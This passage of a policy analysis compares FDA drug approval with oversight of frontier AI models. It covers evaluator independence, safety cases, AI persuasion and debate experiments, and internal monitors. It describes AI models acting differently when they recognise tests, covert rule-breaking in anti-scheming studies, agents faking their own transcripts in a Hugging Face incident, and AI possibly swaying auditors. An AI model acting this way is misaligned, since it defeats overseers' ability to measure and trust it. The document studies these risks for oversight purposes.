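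There is better evidence about deadlines that fall after approval. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) cites a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further research. An AI developer's promise to finish its safety tests after release deserves similar scepticism.

Anthropic published the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 on the day it announced the model, so the public had no time to read it first. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary arrangement for the government to examine a model for up to 30 days before its developer shares it with other trusted partners. The American AI Security Act would make a 30-day review compulsory and allow a 30-day extension. Thirty days contain about 22 working days, the same notice that a drug sponsor normally gives a committee. But by the time a sponsor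 gives that notice, the FDA's reviewers have spent months on the application.

The bill also allows the release to go ahead if the government doesn't finish its review in time. A drug company can't start selling a drug just because the FDA misses its deadline. Under the bill, an understaffed agency would in effect approve every model it didn't examine in time.

On 30 November, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a different kind of delay, a wait of 60 to 90 days before a more capable model could help to build its successors. Anthropic itself plans to try a 14-day wait, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). The wait would help overseers only if they received the evidence at the start of it.

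#### Disclosure of financial ties

The medical evidence on financial ties is mixed, and is clearest for ties to a single firm. In Pham-Kanter's data, members tied only to the sponsor were more likely to vote in its favor, especially if they sat on its advisory board. Members who also worked for competitors showed no clear difference. These findings do not prove that money changed votes.

The closest equivalent would be an AI evaluator that depends on one laboratory. Under Anthropic's draft bill, laboratories could pay the evaluators who examine them, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. This would remove the most obvious incentive to favor the laboratory, but an evaluator would still want to be hired again. If the pattern among FDA advisers held, an evaluator with several competing clients would be less of a worry. The evidence for this is weak, because it comes from one study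 that did not firmly establish the difference between the two kinds of adviser.

An evaluator can depend on a developer for access as well as for money. METR took no payment for its work on Opus 5.5, but it needed Anthropic's permission to do it. Wijk and colleagues admitted that worry about discouraging future invitations had affected some of their drafting. By contrast, an advisory committee member who votes against a drug doesn't need the sponsor's permission to attend the next meeting.

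The FDA also has more people to choose from, because it can look for specialists in universities and hospitals across the country. On some of its committees, few members have ties to industry. Only a few companies build frontier models, so many of the people who know the technology best have probably worked for one of them, own its shares or rely on it for access. Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations lack the staff and security clearances to replace government reviews.

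No American rule appears to require AI evaluators to publish their funding, shareholdings, past employers and terms of access. Publishing these would take little effort and would show readers where to be careful. However, the FDA's experience with public speakers suggests that people may believe moving or confident testimony even after hearing who paid for it.

#### Publication of both sides

When the FDA approved Aduhelm, hospitals and insurers could read the objections of the agency's own statistician, and several declined to use or cover the drug. This is one case, but it shows that a published dissent can still matter after the overseer has ignored it.

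METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol had no such protection. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text. METR had an informal understanding that these teams would look only for confidential material, and it changed no conclusions because of their review. But OpenAI could legally block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. An earlier METR report, on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, includes the same note, so these seem to be OpenAI's usual terms.

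Some secrecy is reasonable, because details of how a model helped with a biological weapon could help someone make one, and a security weakness may still be open when the report comes out. Drug companies have secrets too, but the FDA decides what a sponsor may black out, and a court can settle any dispute. METR's account of GPT-5.6 Sol describes no neutral party who could overrule OpenAI. An AI version of the FDA's procedure could also give overseers the full text and the public a shorter one.

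### Do safety cases invite confirmation bias?

OpenAI wants developers to write safety cases before risky training. These documents are one-sided by design, and engineers in other industries have argued for years about whether that makes them unreliable.

The best-known failure concerns the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that crashed in Afghanistan in 2006. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded that the aircraft's safety case was "riddled with errors" and "missed the key dangers". *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) quotes a passage in which he also called it virtually worthless as a safety tool. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes the effect as a paperwork culture, in which staff spend their time writing elaborate arguments that a system is safe and do little to make it safe.

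Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks the problem lies in the method and not just in careless use of it, and she set out her criticisms in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). People who begin with the conclusion that a system is safe tend toward confirmation bias, looking for evidence that supports the conclusion and overlooking evidence that doesn't. Hobbs goes almost as far in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (2015), writing that research has shown it to be extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of this bias.

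Leveson prefers rules that prescribe what a company must do. On a mailing list for safety engineers, Leveson (2014) argued that confirmation bias does not affect a required process, because the company doesn't choose which information to give the regulator and can't ignore negative results.

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins answer that some objections to safety cases rest on false premises, such as the idea that companies write them only at the end of development, but they accept that confirmation bias is a credible concern. In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, another contributor to the mailing list reported seeing no systematic bias. The writer noted that companies make the same case for a product to a regulator that requires a safety case as they do in civil aviation, which has a different system. This is one person's experience, but it is a fair challenge to the claim that the format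 itself causes the bias.

METR's three estimates show a limit to Leveson's alternative. If METR had simply followed its required process, it would have produced a single figure of 11.3 hours. A prescribed process works well when engineers already know which tests matter. For frontier AI they often don't, and a new model's behavior can make an old test useless.

The FDA counters one-sided arguments by having someone else look for the opposing case. AI developers could do the same by giving a second team the same records and asking it to write the strongest argument that the system is unsafe. The managers deciding whether to continue would read both arguments. The second team should not have worked on the original case, because the FDA officials who spent a year analysing Aduhelm with Biogen ended up siding with the company.

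### Should AI have its own FDA?

Advisers and evaluators can only recommend, but the FDA can keep a drug off the market. People have proposed giving a regulator the same power over AI.

The idea attracted wide attention in 2023. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of the AI industry, told Congress that the United States should create "an FDA-like regulatory regime for AI". That December, *Safe before sale*, from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, set out what oversight of foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind many AI products, could learn from the FDA. According to Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence*, AI companies have already broken voluntary commitments, which led Andrew Strait, an associate director at the institute, to say that nobody could rely on their goodwill. *Certified Safe* (2024) also recommended approval regulation, but said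 the government should take several preparatory steps first.

Carpenter and Ezell have examined the idea most carefully. Daniel Carpenter is a Harvard political scientist and a leading historian of the FDA. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has also funded work on AI safety, supported their paper. Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as a system in which a regulator makes a firm test its product and uses the data to decide whether the firm may proceed to the next stage. Many governments require tests or disclosure from AI developers, but this isn't approval regulation unless the government can also refuse to let a developer proceed.

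#### What a veto adds

A regulator that can refuse permission can also insist on good tests, because companies need the results to get approved. Carpenter and Ezell point out that firms run more tests under such a system than they otherwise would. Firms also have reason to behave well, since most of their future profit depends on products the same regulator has yet to approve. AI developers release new models even more often than drug companies launch drugs, so this incentive should apply to them too.

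The Menaflex case supports the link between a regulator's veto and its access to data, because the FDA's reviewers had little power to demand ReGen's full trial data under the easier approval route. An AI evaluator without legal powers is in an even weaker position.

#### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

Most of the differences in this table come from Carpenter and Ezell.

| | New drug | Frontier AI model |
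|---|---|---|
| Tests | The protocol fixes the main outcome in advance, and the FDA knows which trials are under way | Developers choose their own tests and need not say in advance which result will count |
| Standard of proof | The law requires substantial evidence that the drug works | The law sets no comparable standard for release |
| Product | The molecule stays the same after approval | Developers update models often, and customers can retrain them or connect them to new tools |
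| Harms | Doctors know most of what can go wrong, such as liver damage, and can count the cases | Some of the worst harms have never happened, so nobody can give them a reliable probability |
| Risk before sale | A failed drug sits on the shelf | Thieves could steal an unreleased model, and a model can do harm while its developer is testing it |

Carpenter and Ezell think the two most serious obstacles are that a regulator would struggle to enforce rigorous tests and limits on development, and that nobody has well-established indicators of catastrophic risk. A benchmark score for an AI model is a little like a surrogate endpoint in a drug trial, a measure that researchers use because the outcome they care about takes too long to appear. Researchers can eventually check whether a smaller tumour means a longer life, but they can't easily check whether a benchmark score predicts a catastrophe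 that has never occurred.

Frequent changes to a model are also a practical problem. If a company retrains an approved model, or a customer connects it to new software, the regulator has to decide whether it is a new product. Requiring approval each time would be slow, but ignoring small changes would let developers alter a model step by step until the original test results no longer applied.

A recent bill shows how easily a definition can exclude cases that a law is meant to cover. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous system. But it covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted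 Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The break-in began during a test, and most of the agents ran on an unreleased model, so the law might not have applied to it.

The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, thinks the FDA's approach fits finished applications better than the foundation models underneath them. A regulator can check whether a product is safe and effective for a particular use. The institute's *What can we learn from the FDA model for AI regulation* suggests that financial regulation is a better guide for foundation models because it addresses risks that spread through a whole system.

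Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval regulation for AI. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that a regulator could probably detect it, and the small number of companies makes supervision easier. They also point out that the FDA's powers took most of a century to develop. Its 1906 founding law let the government inspect and remove drugs only after they were on sale. Review before sale came in the 1930s, and the requirement to prove effectiveness came in 1962. But they think learning this slowly would be dangerous with AI, because the worst accidents might leave no chance to learn from them.

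#### The debate in 2026

The Trump administration has ruled out an FDA for AI. Sriram Krishnan, an outgoing White House adviser, said in July that heavy regulation would slow innovation and weaken America's lead over China, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects 'FDA for AI'* (2026). The executive order of 2 June states that its voluntary framework does not authorize compulsory licensing.

The government has blocked models even without a formal veto. In June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release. Officials lifted both restrictions within weeks, after informal negotiations. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) cites these restrictions to argue for a new expert agency with clear legal powers. The episode weakens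 the case against a formal veto, because officials used an informal one without a published standard of proof, a separate review that outsiders could read, or an obvious way to appeal.

Industry leaders have favoured something closer to self-regulation. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Satya Nadella of Microsoft praised the idea. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argued in July that such a body's effectiveness would depend on design choices that people were already making. It could hire experts and update its tests quickly, but the companies it supervised would strongly influence its rules.

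Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning computer scientist, prefers the drug-approval model for AI. He said on a podcast in October that a drug company has to do about a billion dollars' worth of work to convince the FDA, and that AI should face at least the same requirement, according to IT之家's *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026). That cost would hardly stop the largest AI companies, but it could shut out smaller ones.

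Amodei's November proposals come closer to approval regulation than Anthropic's draft bill, which became public six weeks earlier. Under his plan, government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the most advanced models, and the authorities could block training or use if a model's abilities outgrew its safeguards. He also wants independent evaluators to have "employee-like access" inside companies, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Representative Greg Casar rejected the plan as too weak and called for a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control.

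Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to add audits of AI systems that help build other AI systems (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The Democratic majorities fall short of the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto, so a compulsory approval system before 2029 would probably need Trump's signature or many Republican votes.

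The medical cases support giving a regulator the right to obtain records and publish its own reply, even if Congress never creates an approval body. Both rights would also be useful under a FINRA-style system. The case for a general veto is weaker today, because a regulator would have to decide what a developer must prove to show that a model is safe, and METR's experience with GPT-5.6 Sol shows how unreliable the available measurements can be. A veto limited to specific dangers, such as help with biological weapons, would be easier to justify, but it would not cover dangers that nobody had thought to test for.

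## What changes when an AI system presents the case?

In drug regulation, people write the briefing documents and answer the committee's questions. An AI system can do some of this work for its developer, and there are documented examples of this. It could also argue on its own behalf, but there are no documented examples of that.

| What the AI system does | Does it already happen? | Closest example |
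|---|---|---|
| Prepares the developer's evidence | Yes | A Claude-based agent classified the tasks behind Anthropic's figure for AI-led research |
| Answers an overseer's questions | Yes, in investigations | Outside investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse records of the Hugging Face incident, in which the same model had taken part |
| Argues that it is safe or should have more freedom | No public example | A monitor at Anthropic allows or blocks the actions of AI agents |

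It is unclear how much of a system card or risk report is written by AI. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic says AI collaborates on or leads more than 90 per cent of its AI research and development. That figure isn't specific to safety documents, but it would be surprising if Claude had no part in writing them. A company that checks and signs an AI's draft is in much the same position as a drug sponsor that hires consultants, because it is still responsible for the text.

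The closest example to a decision about an AI system's permissions is the monitor on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, where about 30,000 agents were working at any one time in August 2026. The monitor examined each action before the agent carried it out and blocked about one decision in 47,000. Because the monitor checks actions and does not hold a hearing, the evidence on how well AI systems argue comes from experiments on other subjects.

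### How well can AI systems persuade people?

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, the AI systems and human persuaders tried to persuade 6,923 paid online participants.

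In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals on a scale from 0 to 100. They then chatted with an AI system or a person who argued for the proposal, and rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell them which they were talking to. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a neutral topic.

| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement, compared with the control group | How much further AI moved people |
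|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

(AI's lead over the coached debaters comes from a separate analysis of the second experiment.)

The debaters were well placed to succeed. All had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the proposals and were paid for about eight hours of research. The best could win £1,000. For the coached round, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their position.

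In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The human persuaders came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. They increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, and AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

#### Volume matters more than accuracy

The AI seems to have won mostly by writing more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6). The limits also cut the number of checkable factual claims in each conversation from about 37 to 12.

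Across the groups in the first two experiments, the number of checkable claims explained 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims explained only 75 per cent. Participants were also poor at noticing errors, since the share of false claims they heard had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that the other party had lied.

These results strengthen the case for the FDA's limits on the length of documents and presentations, since an AI system can produce any number of plausible claims with almost no effort. But the AI limited to human speed still persuaded people as much as expert debaters did, and the researchers did not measure whether shorter arguments made people's opinions more accurate.

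#### Would overseers react the same way?

When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. This fading is less reassuring for oversight than for elections, because an overseer may decide within hours or days of hearing the case.

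There are better reasons to doubt that overseers would react like these participants, who were members of the public hearing one side of an argument, with little depending on their answers. Committee members have professional knowledge, read the FDA's criticism and can question both sides. In the experiments, AI's lead was slightly smaller among people who knew more about the subject (5.4 points at the 75th percentile of knowledge, compared with 7.0 at the 25th). Hackenburg and colleagues raise the possibility that a misaligned AI could sway the people who audit it, but their experiments did not test this.

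### One advocate or two

Nobody has compared FDA committees with and without an opposing reviewer, but AI researchers have run a similar comparison many times. They ask a judge who knows little about a subject to choose between two answers. In a setup called consultancy, one AI system argues for one answer and the judge can question it, while in debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers. A sponsor with no FDA reviewer to contradict it resembles the AI system in consultancy.

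*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used weaker AI models as judges. When the researchers assigned a single advocate's side at random, judges were more accurate with two advocates than with one on every type of task, including mathematics, coding and logic. But judges who heard a debate did not consistently do better than judges who answered the question themselves, unless the debaters had information the judge lacked. The debaters had such information in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), where debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and more persuasive debaters helped them more.

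When only one advocate presented, greater skill had the opposite effect. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which judges agreed more often with stronger advocates and became less accurate as a result. If both findings hold generally, better AI would improve a two-sided process and make a one-sided one worse.

#### Results with human judges

Two later studies used people as judges and recorded their answers before and after the arguments. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested factual claims about COVID-19. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues chose ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know much about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). They wanted about half of their judges to start with a mistaken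 belief about the subject.

| Study | Advocates | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | Two | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| | One | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Two | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| | One | 51.3% | 48.8% |

In both studies, people improved after hearing two sides but not after hearing one. The COVID-19 study also shows that a single advocate can mislead people who start out with sound views. Judges with mainstream beliefs fell from 63.4 to 55.9 per cent correct after hearing one advocate.

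The gains are modest, however, since 57.6 per cent is not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The percentages Carro and colleagues report are consistent with groups of only 92 and 80 people, and chance would produce a gap as large as the one between the groups' final scores about a quarter of the time. The evidence for improvement within the two-advocate group is stronger (P = 0.028). They also write that the benefit carried over to related questions, but the rise there, from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, could easily be due to chance.

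*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that in an early experiment with human judges, many mistakes arose because a single advocate obscured the relevant evidence. This problem is familiar from drug regulation.

#### Why a good record can hide the problem

In these experiments, the single advocate is wrong half the time by design. Real sponsors are probably right more often than that, which makes one-sided presentations look safer than they are. Suppose a judge follows the advocate's advice a fixed share of the time, f, whether or not it is right. If the advocate is right in a share q of cases, then:

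accuracy = q × f + (1 − q) × (1 − f)

A judge who follows the advocate 80 per cent of the time, whether or not the advocate is right, will be right in 50 per cent of cases if the advocate is right in half of them. If the advocate is right in 95 per cent of cases, the judge will be right in 77 per cent, but will still reject only one bad case in five. An overseer who hears only the developer's AI system could therefore have a good record for years without being able to recognize a dangerous case.

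#### Settling differences before the judge sees them

The FDA exchanges draft slides with device makers before a panel meets, but it exchanges no drafts of combined cancer documents. An AI experiment offers a rough comparison of the two approaches. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI advocates worked through their disagreements together instead of debating. This raised the accuracy of the weakest judges by 6.3 per cent on average but lowered that of two stronger groups by 3.7 and 2.8 per cent. The judges were AI models, so this is weak evidence about committees of specialists, but it is consistent with the worry that experts lose useful information when the two sides settle their differences in private.

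The benefit of an opposing advocate also has limits. Researchers in 2025 tested oversight in four games, including debate and the detection of hidden flaws in code. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that debate worked best of the four at a fixed gap in ability, but that every method worked less well as the system under oversight grew stronger.

### When Claude rates Claude's work

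In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The company published the figure in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* to show the public what happens inside AI laboratories. Claude, whose work was being measured, also did the rating.

Anthropic's staff sampled a fifth of the company's activity each week in July, and a Claude-based agent catalogued 15,000 tasks, according to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i dati*. The scale of AI involvement comes from Epoch AI, an independent research organisation, and runs from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (AI working alone). At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, which counts as AI leading, it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

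With 15,000 tasks, chance has little effect on the result. The risk is that the rater consistently judges borderline cases too high or too low. At least 64 per cent of the work was at level 3, so if Claude had misplaced a tenth of it, the headline figure would be wrong by about six percentage points. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. When critics questioned who had counted the heart attacks in the rosiglitazone trial, the FDA had an independent group judge them again. Nobody outside Anthropic appears to have published a second count of Claude's tasks.

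#### METR's outside check

METR came closest to a second opinion. Its staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They estimated that since October 2025 the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and guessed that about 80 per cent of the acceleration came from using AI. These figures describe speed, so they can't be used to check the claim that Claude leads 26 per cent of the work.

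People weren't reliable raters either. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes informal polls in which employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that they were, on average, around 12 times as productive as usual. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. In May, it had objected to a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report on similar grounds, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

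METR, an outside research group, compared Anthropic's August risk report with a private version and other internal data, and judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

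Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR explains in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details would show rivals how to go faster. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, which is a better arrangement than the non-disclosure agreement under which it reported on GPT-5.6 Sol.

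### Tests that a model can recognize

Unlike a drug in a trial, an AI model can sometimes detect that it is being tested, and it may behave better when it does.

In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, reported on an attempt to train this kind of behaviour away. They taught models to reason, before doing a task, about rules against covert actions such as secretly breaking instructions or hiding information. Across 26 tests, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. The researchers found evidence that this awareness reduced covert actions, and they could not rule out that part of the improvement came from models recognising the tests.

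Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of real tasks but in only 1 per cent of tasks it recognizes as tests, and it recognizes four tests out of five. Testers would measure a rate of 2.8 per cent (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10), less than a third of the true figure. Running more tests of the same kind would narrow the margin of error, but the estimate would stay near 2.8 per cent.

Drug researchers deal with a related problem by hiding from patients and doctors who is getting the drug. AI testers have to hide from the system that it is being tested, and this probably gets harder as models improve.

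### AI on the overseer's side

Overseers use AI too. In June 2025 the FDA launched Elsa, an AI tool for its staff, from scientific reviewers to investigators. They can use it to summarize reports of side effects, compare drug labels and write code (McNulty, 2025, *FDA Launches Agency-Wide AI Tool to Aid in Scientific Review*).

The public evidence on Elsa's accuracy is poor and contradictory. That June, FDA officials said Elsa cannot hallucinate (invent information) when staff use it on document libraries, RAPS reported. A month later, anonymous agency sources described it as "confidently hallucinating" studies that don't exist, and the commissioner acknowledged the problem, according to PharmExec's *Can AI Accelerate Clinical Review at FDA?* (2025). Both accounts could be true if staff got the invented studies when they asked questions outside a library, but one expert told BioSpace that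 such models can hallucinate even when summarizing documents. It was unclear whether the FDA could effectively measure Elsa's accuracy (*FDA’s AI Rollout Raises Questions Around Readiness, Legality*), and the agency does not seem to have published an error rate since.

The FDA's main safeguard is that human reviewers verify the citations. This should catch an invented study, but it won't catch a summary that leaves out an awkward result, because everything the summary cites is real. Omissions were already the hardest thing for committee members to notice in a sponsor's document, and an AI summary adds another stage at which they can happen.

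Elsa can now do much more than summarise. According to Hogan Lovells, version 4.0, from spring 2026, can generate documents and analyse numerical data, and the FDA has brought more than 40 sources of application data together on one platform. This could help with reading patient files, the slowest part of a review. Thomas Marciniak read the files of about one patient in eight in the rosiglitazone trial, and an AI system could read them all. Somebody would need to test it on old applications to find out whether it would spot the doubtful cases he found.

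AI judges have done less well than people in the experiments with advocates. In one comparison by Carro and colleagues, hearing a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent but appeared to lower Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent. Most of the AI judges showed no improvement comparable to that of the human judges. Carro and colleagues also mention research in which AI debaters learned to exploit the weaker AI judge that was training them. A sponsor might do something similar on purpose. Elsa now runs on Google's Gemini, so a company could revise its documents and test them on a public version of Gemini until the summaries were favourable, much as it rehearses in front of a mock panel. There is no evidence that any company has done this.

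AI developers already depend on AI readers far more than the FDA does. Anthropic's second monitoring system, which reviews agents' work afterwards, flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passes about 50 to people. Business Today puts the flagged share at one or two transcripts per thousand. By that estimate, people see about one transcript in one to two million through this route. If the AI reviewers consistently misjudged some kind of misconduct, the human reviewers would never learn of it from the cases they received.

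### Where the comparison with a sponsor fails

#### No payments to disclose

An AI system has no shares, consulting fees or travel expenses. It may still favour its developer because of the training or instructions the company gave it, which a form listing payments would not show. The nearest equivalent to a financial disclosure would be to give overseers the system's instructions and a description of what its training rewarded. The developer's financial interest remains, since a model that answers questions on a company's behalf is part of the company's presentation.

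Disclosure may not help much. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

#### Many overseers at once

A sponsor presents its case to the whole committee in public, and a transcript records what everyone heard. An AI system could hold a separate private conversation with each overseer and choose different arguments for each. The overseers might also start to make the same mistakes as each other.

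Suppose nine panel members each have a 65 per cent chance of judging a case correctly. If they judge independently, the majority is right about 83 per cent of the time. If all nine rely on one AI system that is right 65 per cent of the time, the panel is also right only 65 per cent of the time, even if its vote is unanimous. Nobody has tested this calculation with real overseers. Recording every conversation with the AI system and sharing the records with the whole panel would restore some of what a public meeting provides.

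Overseers also have more to examine with an AI system than with a sponsor's spokesman, who gives one answer and keeps his reasoning private. They can compare the model's answers to many rewordings of one question and sometimes read its written reasoning.

#### The speaker is also the product

The biggest difference is that the AI system may itself be under review. A model's statement that it is safe is useful to overseers only if an unsafe model would answer differently. A model that had learned to deceive would give the same answer, so the statement alone is almost no evidence of safety. Records that a model writes can be unreliable too. In the Hugging Face incident, some agents faked part of their own transcripts.

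Overseers can reasonably ask a model for facts they can check elsewhere, such as which files it changed, and use its explanations as leads. The FDA treats a drug company's word about its trial similarly, so it asks for the patients' records. Those records come from doctors and patients, but some of the records of an AI system's behaviour come from the system itself.

An overseer can also tell an AI system to argue against itself. Carro and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of every question, whereas the FDA could not realistically ask AstraZeneca's professors to make the case against camizestrant with equal effort. But their questions were about subjects like supersonic aircraft, in which the model had no stake. Researchers would still have to show that a model argues as hard for restricting itself as for its own freedom. Two copies of one model may also miss the same flaws.
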